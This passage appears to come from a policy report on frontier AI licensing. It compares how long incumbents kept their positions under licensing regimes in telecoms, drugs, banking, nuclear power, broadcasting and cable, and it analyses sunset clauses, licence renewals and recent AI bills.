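British mobile telephony is a useful contrast because licensing began there at about the same time. Cellnet and Vodafone received the first two licences, and the government allocated two more in 1989. By 2003 the four networks had similar market shares. The early licensees had lost their head start because none of the four had inherited a national network and demand was growing fast. Yet together the four still had over 90 percent of the retail market, and Ofcom described the licensing barriers to building another network as high.

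### Medicines

A new brand-name drug is usually the only version sold until another company sells a generic, a copy with the same active ingredient. Grabowski, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition*, studied 356 new drugs whose first generic went on sale between 1995 and 2019. For generics that arrived in 2017–2019, the average time since the brand-name drug's launch was 14.1 years. The average was 13.0 years for drugs with yearly sales above $250 million.

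The best-selling drugs lose their protection sooner because more companies want to copy them. Of these drugs, 93 percent faced at least one patent challenge, on average six years after launch. High profits can therefore attract competitors who end an incumbent's position, if the law allows them to challenge it.

Other estimates for ordinary drugs are close to these. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2021) found a median of 14.4 years for small-molecule drugs, which companies make by chemical synthesis. It found a median of 21.5 years for biologics, which come from living cells and are harder to copy, but its data included only four of them. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* reports 14 to 18 years for its four drugs, with the longest period for Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis treatment.

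All these figures leave out drugs that nobody has copied yet. In a sample of 203 drugs, *Modification patents across multiple NDAs in pharmaceutical protections* found 68 with no approved generic in September 2025, and the main patent had expired on 64 of those. Later patents on modified versions may be protecting some of these drugs, and others may have too few patients to interest a second manufacturer. Either way, averaging only the drugs with generics makes exclusivity look shorter than it is.

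The licence itself explains only a small part of the 14 years. *Predicting patent challenges for small-molecule drugs* explains that American law stops the FDA from approving a generic for four years after it approves a new patented small-molecule drug. Patents explain most of the rest. They last 20 years from application, but companies often apply before the FDA has approved the drug, so some of the term runs out before sales begin. The law can restore up to five years on one key patent, but the extended protection can't run past 14 years after approval. This cap is probably one reason the averages are near 14 years.

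The long wait for generic drugs is mostly deliberate. Congress let drug companies charge high prices for a time to pay for research. An AI licence would not create a patent, and its holder would get no such period unless the legislature added one.

### Banks and nuclear reactors

British banking incumbents lost market share slowly even though newcomers were free to apply for a license. The four largest banks (Lloyds, RBS, Barclays and HSBC) had 77 percent of personal current accounts in 2010, according to the Independent Commission on Banking. Their share had risen in 2009, when Lloyds TSB took over the struggling HBOS. By 2015 it had fallen to about 70 percent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority. At that rate of decline, it would halve in 36 years.

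Even that overstates how much customers moved. In 2013 Lloyds had to split off some of its branches as a new bank, TSB, which started with about 4 percent of the country's accounts. If those accounts had stayed with Lloyds, the four banks' share would have fallen only to about 74 percent, and the half-life would be nearly 90 years. The share changes so slowly that leaving out this one reorganisation more than doubles the estimated half-life.

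A new bank in Britain needed a licence, but it also had to persuade people to move their salaries and standing orders. When Metro Bank opened in 2010, it was the first new high-street bank in over a century. The Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3 percent of personal customers switched banks in a year. Phone-based banks such as Monzo and Starling have done better, with about 8 percent of accounts by 2021, although many people opened one as a second account and kept their main account where it was.

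The number of companies operating American nuclear reactors fell from more than forty in the mid-1990s to roughly half that by the 2010s, mostly because incumbents bought one another. The decline is therefore a misleading measure of whether incumbents kept their position. When several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities with a single plant often sold it to a company that already ran others and could spread the costs of engineers, spare parts and regulatory staff across several plants.

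Hardly any nuclear operators were new. The two large reactors that started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 belong to a group that already ran two reactors there. Holtec, which bought the closed Palisades plant in Michigan in 2022 and began working to restart it, is closer to a new entrant, but it had supplied equipment to the industry for decades. Licensing a reactor is slow and expensive, but so is building one, and for much of this period electricity demand was flat and gas was cheap, so nobody can say how many more operators there would have been under lighter licensing.

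The table lists these durations with their likely causes. Separating the effect of the licence from that of the other barriers is a matter of judgement, because most of these industries had both at the same time.

| Case | How long the position lasted | What the licence did | What else protected incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1913–1984 | About 70 years of dominance | Made interstate rivals get a certificate from 1934 | The cost of a second national network; control of local lines |
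| AT&T long distance after 1984 | Revenue share halved in 13 years | Little; price rules held AT&T back | An existing network and customers' habits |
| BT fixed telephony | Revenue share halved in 26 years | Kept out all but one rival until 1991 | Sunk capital in local lines |
| US brand-name drugs | About 14 years to the first generic | Barred generic approval for four years | Patents, for most of the period |
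| UK current accounts | Half-life of 36 years at the 2010–2015 rate, or nearly 90 without the TSB split | Made entry slower; size of the effect unknown | Customers who rarely switch; scale; mergers |
| US reactor operators | Number roughly halved, with hardly any new firms | Added cost and delay; size of the effect unknown | Sunk capital, scale and weak demand |

The licence's own contribution to an incumbent's position is easiest to isolate in British telephony, where it lasted about seven years, and in American medicines, where it lasted about four. Incumbents in both kept their positions much longer because something other than the licence then sustained them.

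### How long a lead lasts in AI

No country has licensed frontier models for long enough to produce a similar series, but there is some evidence of how fast positions change without a licence. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys corporate buyers, estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' use of language models fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by the middle of 2025, a half-life of a year and a half. Menlo's estimate should be treated with some caution because it is an investor in Anthropic, which came first in the 2025 survey. Even so, the true half-life would have to be eight times as long as the estimate implies to match AT&T's.

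The lead has passed between companies even more often among AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for most of its first year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024, and by March 2025 models from Google and xAI had led as well. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, reached the top in under two years. It had billions of dollars and did not have to wait for a licence. Although the votes measure what people like, which is not quite the same as capability, and developers can tune a model to please voters, xAI had become a real competitor.

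The leading developers have kept their position better as a group than individually. Menlo estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 69 percent of corporate use in 2023 and 77 percent in mid-2025. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, counted the same three as the major providers to companies in April 2026. Similarly, British mobile operators overtook one another, but the group stayed much the same. A short half-life for the leader therefore doesn't show that a licensing system is open to newcomers, because the first few licence holders could compete fiercely for the lead while the system kept every later developer out.

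Open-weight models provide competition from outside that group. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so other companies can build on them without paying for the original training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. A licensing law could lengthen it. Regulators have good reason to be stricter about published weights, because nobody can recall them, but extra months of review would also leave closed models with less competition during that time.

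Prices fall quickly too. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. By the half-life formula, it halved on average every three months or slightly less.

This makes delay much more important than it is in the older industries. Suppose a regulator takes nine months longer to approve an unfamiliar developer's model than an incumbent's. For a drug with 14 years before its first generic, nine months is about 5 percent of the period. In AI, it would be three times the open-weight lag Epoch measured. At the rate in the Stanford figures, the price of an equally capable model would fall to about a ninth of its starting level while the newcomer waited, leaving the newcomer's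 model out of date and too expensive. The newcomer could train a smaller, cheaper one, but if that counted as a new model, it would have to wait for approval again.

The same speed makes an old approval less valuable. An incumbent gains more from getting its next model approved first, and the familiarity that Carpenter found in drug reviews would help it do so.

AI developers may also come to control something their competitors need, as BT did with its lines. A developer can sell access to its model to companies whose products compete with its own. In Besanson's mathematical model of this situation, the developer weighs the customers it could win by giving those companies slower or less reliable service against the fees it would lose if they left. It has less reason to degrade service when the companies can switch easily, and software that routes requests among several developers' models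 makes switching easier. It has more reason to do so when a company's product is built closely around one model's features.

Besanson expects a more durable advantage when a developer reserves its strongest model for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Competition among ordinary models does not erode that advantage. This result is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. A developer may have sound safety reasons for restricting a model, but public rankings can then understate how far ahead the leader is. A regulator that approves a model only for certain customers is also choosing which companies use it first.

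Market shares would reveal such problems too late, because the newcomers that might have challenged a leader could run out of money during the several years it takes to see that its share isn't falling. A regulator could expose the problems sooner by publishing how long first-time and returning applicants wait for a decision on comparable models. If first-time applicants regularly waited longer than the leading developers take to replace their models, most of the applicants' models would be out of date before they could be sold.

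## Sunset clauses: ending the law or the restriction on a set date

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to find the votes to keep it, rather than leaving opponents to find the votes to repeal it. In AI licensing, a sunset could end the whole scheme, or it could end just one restriction, such as a cap on the number of licensees, and leave the safety duties in place.

### The case for a sunset

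Nobody who writes a licensing law in 2028 can know which models will be dangerous in 2035, so parts of the law will turn out to be wrong. Legislators are busy and seldom go back to old laws. An end date gives them a reason to, and by then they will have several years of evidence. Supporters of licensing also have to persuade legislators to renew the law, rather than opponents having to get it repealed, which helps start-ups that could never do so.

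The point about ignorance is hard to dispute. The rest of the case for sunset clauses is weaker, because a legislature can quickly renew a law without examining it. Requiring supporters of a rule to argue for keeping it helps most when the people who gain from the rule are weak or scattered. Licensing may benefit companies that already hold licences, and they would gladly argue for renewal.

### State reviews of licensed occupations

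Since the 1970s, about 36 American states have passed sunset laws, which require periodic reviews of bodies such as the boards that license barbers. A board can close after its review unless the legislature continues it. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) looked nationwide for occupations that had stopped needing a state licence over the previous 40 years and found eight cases.

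Only some of the eight licences ended because of sunset reviews. After such reviews, Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers, who inspect eggs against a light, in 1994. Courts struck down the licences for private investigators in Colorado and interior designers in Alabama. Some of the other occupations had almost disappeared. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it ended their licence, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. People later tried to bring back half of the eight licences. Alabama dropped its state licence for barbers in 1983 and restored it in 2013.

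Reviewers usually recommended keeping a licence, and when they didn't, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature voted each time to continue. In 1982, 1992 and 2012, Maryland's reviewers recommended that the state stop licensing foresters. The reviews also took so much time and money that about half the states with sunset laws repealed or suspended them.

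Thornton and Timmons attribute much of this to lobbying. They also cite a "ratchet" that the economist William White identified. A state that introduces a licence often exempts people already in the trade, so the supply of workers shrinks and pay rises only slowly. If the state later abolishes the licence, newcomers can enter and pay can fall at once. Licence holders therefore have more to lose from abolition than they gained at the start. The same could happen in AI if a law gave existing developers their licences automatically.

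The small number of abolitions doesn't prove that the reviews failed, because some of the licences presumably deserved to survive and a count of abolitions misses smaller reforms. But in Hawaii and Maryland, the licences survived even though reviewers were willing to recommend abolition. A handful of AI developers could organise to keep licensing more easily than thousands of barbers could, but they might also meet stronger opposition, because large companies that buy AI services would want more suppliers.

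Asking better questions in sunset reviews might help a little. Since 2013 Texas has required its sunset commission to consider whether a licence is the least restrictive way to protect the public, and how it affects competition. In 2014 the commission's staff recommended ending six health licences, though the legislature still had to agree.

### Energy rules since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies that regulate energy to put end dates on their rules. Under the White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, existing rules would end after one year and new ones after no more than five. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, after asking the public about its costs and benefits. The order exempted permitting systems authorised by statute.

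The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, read that exemption broadly. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) counted the agency's standards for licence holders and applicants as part of a permitting system, which left the vast majority of its rules without an end date. The NRC gave end dates mainly to unused or redundant rules, including a procedure last used in the 1970s, two types of hearing that had never been used, and several rules that duplicated others. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) described the effect on the commission's regulation as modest.

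One of the more substantial rules chosen required designers of new reactors to show that the core would stay cool, or the containment building intact, if a large airliner hit the plant. The NRC now thought the safety gain too small to justify the cost. After objections, it withdrew the end date in January 2026, then reissued it in April. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the rule will end on 8 April 2027 unless the commission extends it.

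Other agencies went no further. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put end dates on 53 rules. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations* cites one that required notices on floppy disks. FERC dropped one rule from the list after an objection, and the rest were due to end on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extended them. The Department of Energy withdrew its sunset rule in July 2026 but left an identical proposal pending. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), one critic had complained that rules could expire even if the department never held the consultations it had promised.

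The order was sweeping, but it led to only modest cuts, and the licensing standards that matter most to a new reactor company didn't change. The NRC had good reason to keep those standards because it has a legal duty to protect the public and can't let necessary rules lapse. An AI regulator would probably do the same if it could choose which of its own rules should expire. If Congress wants a restriction on entry to end, it will have to name that restriction in the law.

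### Deadlock, bargaining and lobbying

Congress can miss a deadline even when almost everyone wants to renew a law. A federal programme once required high-risk chemical plants to get government approval for their plans to keep terrorists out. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme lapsed on 28 July, and two years later Congress still had not restored it.

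Disputes over other issues can also affect whether a law is renewed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte included an extension to 2035 in their AI bill, which tied the older law's renewal to the debate over AI.

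A shorter sunset gives Congress more chances to fix a bad law, but also more chances to let a good one lapse. Suppose Congress has a one in ten chance of missing each renewal deadline. Over 21 years, a law with a seven-year sunset faces three deadlines, and the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With a three-year sunset, it faces seven deadlines and the chance rises to 52 percent. The one in ten figure is invented, and in practice a lapse might make Congress more careful next time.

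Legislators may also like having a deadline, because companies that need a renewal have to keep asking for it. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2015. Budget rules, which make a short extension look cheaper, also contributed to the delay, so the history doesn't prove that legislators wanted favours. It does show that a temporary law can last for decades and keep the companies that rely on it lobbying for renewal.

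Large AI developers would have more influence than newcomers at each deadline, partly because a start-up founded the year before might not have a lobbyist yet. The large developers could press for renewal if the licence protected them. If it had become a nuisance, they could help block renewal, which is usually easier than passing a bill. They could also offer their support in exchange for changes, such as a new test that their models already pass.

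### Britain's seven-year promise

Britain's telephone duopoly is a more encouraging example, because the end date applied only to a restriction on entry. The government promised to license only BT and Mercury for seven years from November 1983, after which it would review the policy. The licensing law had no end date, so BT and Mercury would still need licences whatever the outcome of the review.

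The review began on time. In November 1990 the trade secretary, Peter Lilley, told Parliament that he proposed to end the duopoly (Hansard (1990), the official record of debates). He confirmed the decision the following March. From then on the government would grant a licence unless it had a specific reason not to (Hansard (1991)). Lilley said in a written answer that by July it had five formal applications and more than 20 strong expressions of interest (Hansard (1991)).

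Besides lifting the cap, the 1991 decision let cable companies sell telephone service in their own right, where previously they had needed to work with BT or Mercury. It also gave the regulator the power to let customers keep their numbers when they changed company. Lilley added another temporary restriction, this time to protect the newcomers. He barred telephone companies from holding a national broadcasting licence for at least ten years, so that BT could not use its national network to compete with cable television while the cable companies were still building theirs.

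Some of the promised help did not come on time. Lilley expected most customers to have equal access within five years, but the regulator decided in 1996 not to require it. The government also kept part of the old protection. According to the OECD, only BT and Mercury could run their own international networks until the end of 1996, when the government licensed a first group of 44 companies to do so.

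While the promise lasted, Mercury concentrated on profitable business customers and showed little interest in building local networks. The OECD reports that critics thought the duopoly gave Mercury a false sense of security. But Mercury did not get terms for connecting its calls to BT's network until October 1985, so it had only about five years to compete properly. The OECD also notes that nobody had fully analysed whether such duopolies worked. Still, a fixed promise to early licensees limits what the government can do if they turn out to be poor competitors.

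Several conditions helped end this restriction when so many barbers' licences survived. The government had a majority and wanted more competition. Companies had known for seven years when the promise would run out, and around 200 of them responded to the consultation. Perhaps most importantly, ministers already had the power to issue more licences, so BT and Mercury could not keep rivals out just by delaying a bill. The duopoly was also easier to end because no safety rule depended on it.

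### End dates in AI bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June 2026 draft by Trahan and Obernolte, contained two provisions that would have expired on the same day, after three years. One would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the other would have required independent audits of large frontier developers. If Congress then did nothing, states would get their powers back and the audit requirement would end.

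Under that arrangement, developers would want to keep the override and safety groups would want to keep the audits, so they might agree to renew both, or fail to agree and lose both. There would be little evidence by the deadline, perhaps only four rounds of reports, because developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor and audits would then take place every six months. Roll Call reports that safety groups opposed the override despite its end date.

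Hawley and Blumenthal chose a longer period in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Department of Energy would run a testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. It would also update its recommendations to Congress every year, so legislators would have recent evidence at the deadline.

But the bill sets an end date for the programme and none for the ban on releasing an advanced model without taking part in it. If the bill is read literally, developers could not comply once the programme closed, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model. A court would more likely decide that the duty had ended with the programme. A sunset clause needs to state what happens to every duty that depends on the part that ends, so that nobody has to find out in court.

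The European Union's AI Act has review dates but no general sunset clause. The European Commission must report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the report is late, or legislators ignore it, the law continues. This avoids an accidental gap in safety rules, but a newcomer harmed by one of the rules has to persuade the EU to change it.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act puts end dates on individual government orders. In the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of danger. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

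An end date makes sense here because officials would be acting quickly on incomplete evidence. The restriction would lapse unless the government justified renewing it. Even so, a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding, which would be hardest on a start-up with no other product. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use another power to avoid the time limits.

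| Measure | What ends | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Override of state laws; independent audits | 3 years after enactment | States regain their powers and federal audits stop |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal testing programme | 7 years after enactment | The release ban remains, with no programme to join |
| EU AI Act | Nothing; the Commission reports | By August 2029, then every 4 years | The law continues |
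| FRONTIER Act, July version | Each emergency order | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final) | The restriction on the model ends |

### If the law lapsed in the year capabilities jumped

Suppose the imaginary licensing law of 2028 is due to end on 30 June 2035 and allows at most five licensed developers. In February 2035, one of them finishes a model that can attack a power grid with almost no human help. Two competitors are a few months behind. Some of the government's best evaluators have already left because they didn't know whether their jobs would exist in July.

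Nearly everyone in Congress agrees that somebody should test the new model. But one group of legislators will vote for renewal only if the bill also overrides state AI laws, and another group won't accept that, so the deadline passes without a renewal. From 1 July, all five developers and anyone else can release whatever they like. If the same law contained the government's emergency powers, those have expired too.

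New companies can now enter freely, but that may not last. If there is a serious attack in September, Congress will want a new law within weeks. It will turn to the people who understand the technology, most of whom work for the five companies, and will have little time to ask how the rules affect anyone else. The new law could be worse for newcomers than the one that lapsed.

A frightening new model might instead break the deadlock, and the deadline might push Congress to replace rules written for the much weaker models of 2028, which would be a real benefit. But Congress could also amend a permanent law after a jump in capabilities, and the old safety duties would still apply during the debate. A sunset law could reduce the problem by extending the duties for a year if Congress missed the deadline, although legislators who know they have an extra year may well use it.

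### Ending only the cap and the early privileges

Now suppose only the cap of five expires on 30 June 2035. Congress is just as deadlocked, but every developer still needs a licence, and the dangerous model still has to pass its tests. A sixth company, however, can now apply. To keep it out, the original five would have to win a new vote in Congress, so the deadlock now works against them.

The same approach would suit other privileges for early licence holders. A law might give existing developers a licence without the full examination, or priority in testing. These privileges might be reasonable when the system starts in 2028, but they would be harder to defend seven years later. A company that lost them could still keep its licence if it met the ordinary standard.

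This kind of sunset would leave an expensive safety test in place, because the test is a safety duty, even though it can keep newcomers out as effectively as a cap. Congress would have to review the test and vote on a better one. Some people also support a cap for safety reasons. If they are right, letting it expire would reduce safety, and the regulator should report on that effect well before the expiry date, while Congress still has time to extend or raise the cap.

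The regulator would also need enough staff to examine the extra applicants. If it can examine five developers a year and fifteen apply when the cap ends, some will wait about three years for an answer, and the original five licensees will keep much of their protection in the meantime.

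## What happens when licences expire

When one company's licence expires, rather than the whole law, the regulator can refuse to renew it. In nuclear power, telecoms, medicines and banking, however, regulators have renewed nearly every licence whose holder asked, and legislators have often later extended the licence term or removed the time limit. These records give little support to the idea that expiring licences loosen an incumbent's hold on a market.

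### American reactors

Congress limited reactor licences to 40 years in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* attributes the limit to economic and antitrust considerations, not to any limit of the technology. Congress took the idea of a renewable licence from radio. According to NRC, Congress chose 40 years because customers typically took about that long to pay off a power plant through their bills.

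Reactor owners can renew their licences for 20 years at a time. NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists 98 reactors with renewed licences as of January 2026, from 62 applications, and no refusals. Owners withdrew applications for three reactors. One was Crystal River 3 in Florida, which had a damaged containment building. Its owner retired it two weeks after the withdrawal. The other two were at Diablo Canyon in California, whose owner had planned to close the plant but applied again in 2023 after the state reversed its position on the closure. That application was still under review in January 2026.

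If the commission refused 5 percent of applications, the chance of seeing no refusals in 62 would be 0.95⁶², or about 4 percent, so the true rate is probably below 5 percent. But a count of refusals leaves out plants whose owners never apply. The NRC notes that the choice to apply belongs to the owner and usually depends on the plant's finances and on whether it can meet the requirements. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was supposed to be a test case for renewal in the early 1990s. When the commission's staff questioned the condition of its reactor vessel, the owner closed the plant rather than pay to settle the matter.

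The commission also grants second renewals, which take a reactor from 60 years to 80. In 2022 it shortened two licences it had already renewed this way, for Peach Bottom and Turkey Point, so that they would expire in the early 2030s. Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* attributes this to the wording of a general environmental study the commission had relied on, which covered only a plant's initial renewal. A later list from NEI, the industry's trade association, shows both plants licensed into the 2050s again.

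Reviews of first renewals took from 17 months to more than 11 years. A slow review did the owner little harm, because a reactor whose owner applies by the deadline can keep running past its expiry date until the commission decides. The review for the two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, lasted from April 2007 to September 2018. The reactors kept generating electricity after their original licences expired in 2013 and 2015. Diablo Canyon's owner missed the deadline, but the commission granted it an exemption.

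When a regulator is slow, an incumbent can lawfully keep operating while it waits for its licence to be renewed, but a new company has nothing to sell until it gets its first licence. This rule makes sense for electricity, since nobody wants a city to lose power because of a paperwork backlog. But if an AI law copied it, a shortage of examiners would hold up new developers while licensed ones carried on, even though every licence had the same expiry date.

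Some reactors closed during these years, but seldom because of licensing. At least ten of the 98 shut down after their owners won renewal. Kewaunee in Wisconsin got its extra 20 years in February 2011 and closed in May 2013, before those years began. Its owner had failed to find a buyer and blamed low electricity prices. Vermont Yankee, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim followed between 2014 and 2019, also largely because of cost. Indian Point is a more mixed case because it closed under a settlement with New York State, which had opposed its renewal for years.

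Cheap natural gas was a major reason the reactors closed, and gas plants don't need a nuclear licence. Companies have since taken steps to reopen three of the ten reactors, partly to supply data centres. How well the incumbents did therefore depended more on competitors outside the licensing system than on licence renewal. In AI, those competitors might be developers of models just below the licensing threshold.

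### Broadcasting and cable television

Congress modelled the reactor licence on radio licensing. Under the Communications Act of 1934, broadcasting licences originally lasted at most three years. When a licence came up for renewal, anyone could apply for the same frequency, and the FCC would hold a comparative hearing to decide which applicant would serve the public better. Incumbents almost always won, because the FCC gave them credit for a decent broadcasting record, which a challenger could not have.

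The most famous exception came in 1969, when the FCC took Boston's Channel 5 from WHDH, a station owned by a local newspaper company, and awarded it to a group of local investors. The case was unusual because private contacts between the newspaper's publisher and the FCC's chairman had tainted the original award, and the station had never held an ordinary full-term licence. Broadcasters elsewhere were still alarmed and asked for protection. In 1970 the FCC announced that it would prefer any incumbent with a record of substantial service, but a court struck down the policy a year later.

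Comparative hearings also had faults. Some challengers applied only in the hope that the station would pay them to withdraw, and in 1989 the FCC limited such payments. Contests could also last for years. RKO General, which owned another Boston television station, faced a rival application in 1969 but kept broadcasting until it lost the station in 1982, after the FCC found that it had not been fully honest about its parent company's misconduct.

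Congress abolished comparative renewal in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, writing into law a presumption of renewal that already existed in practice. The FCC must now renew a broadcaster's licence if the station has served the public interest and has committed neither serious violations nor a pattern of smaller ones. It may not consider whether another applicant would do better, and it can consider other applicants only after refusing the incumbent. The Act also raised the maximum licence term to eight years.

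The most extreme renewal figures come from American cable television, where a company needs a franchise, a local government's permission to run cables through its streets and sell service. *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) cites a count by the economist Mark Zupan of 3,516 franchise renewal decisions in the 1980s. Local governments removed the incumbent in seven of them, about one in 500. Five AI developers on four-year licences would face five renewals every four years. A regulator that refused renewals at the same rate would remove a developer about once in 400 years.

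Perhaps few cable companies lost their franchises because few deserved to. Critics of franchising had warned that a company would promise a town a great deal to win the franchise and then break its word. *Cable Franchise Renewals* (Zupan, 1989) gave theoretical reasons why such behaviour might be the exception, and tested for it in the terms of recent renewals. Prager (1990) surveyed local officials and found that companies took some advantage of towns, though not severely, and that concern for their reputations seemed to restrain them. Even so, a removal rate of 0.2 percent is very low for an industry that drew many complaints.

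The law explains part of it. According to Neeman and Orosel, the Cable Communications Act of 1984 made it harder for a local government to refuse renewal. It could refuse only if the company had violated its franchise agreement and had been given a fair chance to put things right. Neeman and Orosel also argue more generally that bad service is often easy to see but hard to prove. A whole town may know that its cable company neglects repairs, yet the council's lawyers may be unable to show a judge which clause of the agreement this breaks. The company can also prepare for a court case by giving bad service only in ways that are difficult to document.

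An AI regulator would often be in the council's position. Its examiners might come to think that a developer treats safety tests as a formality, writing them late and ignoring awkward results, even though it files every required document on time. If the regulator must prove a violation to refuse renewal, that developer will keep its licence.

Neeman and Orosel propose letting a rival bid for a licence that only one firm can hold at a time. In each period of their model, a rival can make a bid, the incumbent can respond, and the higher bid wins. If the bids are equal, the incumbent keeps the licence only if it has provided good service. The regulator therefore doesn't have to prove anything in court, but its judgement of the service decides ties.

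Suppose a licence holder earns $10 million a year from good service and $14 million from poor service, but loses its licence after one year of poor service. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $10 million a year for ever is worth $100 million today, while a single year at $14 million is worth about $12.7 million. The holder does better by serving its customers well and keeping the licence. Low turnover of licences could therefore be a sign that the threat of losing them works, as long as the threat is real.

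The scheme would work badly for frontier AI. The firms in the model all have the same technology and costs, and they compete for a natural monopoly, such as a single cable network. If the number of AI licences is unlimited, a rival can apply for its own. If a government caps the number, a wealthy incumbent could buy a licence that would otherwise go to a promising newcomer. The result also depends on firms using fairly simple strategies. Neeman and Orosel show that without this assumption there are other stable outcomes in which service stays poor.

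### Spectrum licences without an end date

Mobile operators have also been getting longer terms. The licences Ofcom sold for 4G in 2013 have an initial term of 20 years and then continue indefinitely for an annual fee. Since 2018, European law has required member states to give operators at least 20 years of predictability, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed even longer terms. Operators argue that they can't justify spending billions on masts if they might lose the frequencies soon afterwards.

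Even when spectrum licences are permanent, a newcomer with enough money can usually buy one from its holder, and an annual fee gives operators a reason to sell frequencies they hardly use. An AI company could not simply sell its safety licence, because the regulator would have granted it after examining that company's staff, security and procedures. If AI licences became permanent, new firms would have to rely on the regulator to issue more of them.

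### Europe's five-year renewals for medicines

The European Union has just abandoned routine expiry for authorisations to sell most medicines. Under the old rules, an authorisation lasted five years. After one renewal it normally had no end date, though the authority could ask for another renewal if it had safety concerns (Abreu Advogados, *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products*, 2026).

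In 2023, the European Commission proposed dropping the five-year renewal for medicines, which it presented as a way to reduce the regulatory burden. Pink Sheet's *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals* reports that the Commission relied on a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which had called the requirement "inefficient". Companies must already report side effects throughout a product's life, and regulators can suspend or withdraw an authorisation at any time, so a review after five years may repeat earlier work.

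Prescrire, a French medical journal that takes no drug company advertising, urged legislators to keep the renewals and warned that abolishing them would harm patients. The argument has some merit. Continuous monitoring responds to warning signs, whereas a fixed date makes somebody reconsider the whole medicine even without one, including whether its benefits still look as large as they did at first. But neither side was arguing about competition, and a renewal that depends only on whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks would not transfer sales to a rival.

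The European Parliament gave final approval to the EU's new pharmaceutical legislation on 25 November 2026. The paediatric research network EPTRI reports in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) that the regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December and that most of their provisions will apply from December 2028. The old rules continue until then.

Under the compromise text of the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), a medicine's authorisation is valid for an unlimited period by default, but the Commission can still limit it to five years on safety grounds. A medicine approved before its maker has comprehensive clinical data gets a one-year authorisation. The maker must renew it every year for the first three years and every two years after that. It can get an ordinary authorisation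 once it has met the conditions, such as finishing its studies.

So legislators kept short terms only where the regulator is waiting for particular evidence. They also kept the protection for licence holders that applied to Indian Point. A company that applies for renewal at least nine months before a five-year authorisation expires can keep selling until the Commission decides.

### The Bank of England's purchased renewals

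The Bank of England's early history shows how an incumbent can turn an expiry date to its advantage. A group of investors founded the Bank in 1694 by lending the government £1.2 million, and received a charter of limited length in return. In 1708 Parliament barred any other bank in England with more than six partners from issuing banknotes. This forced rivals to stay small, because most large banks at the time would have raised their money by issuing notes.

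The Bank of England's charter came up for renewal repeatedly. Lawrence Broz and Richard Grossman, in *Paying for Privilege* (2004), describe the renewals as bargains in which the Bank paid for its privileges.

| Year of renewal | Years left on the old charter | New earliest end date | What the government received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1708 | 2 | 1732 | £400,000 without extra interest |
| 1713 | 19 | 1742 | Help with £1.2 million of short-term government debt |
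| 1742 | 0 | 1764 | A £1.6 million loan without interest |
| 1764 | 0 | 1786 | A gift of £110,000 and a £1 million loan |
| 1781 | 5 | 1812 | A £2 million loan at 3 percent |
| 1800 | 12 | 1833 | A £3 million loan, interest-free for six years |

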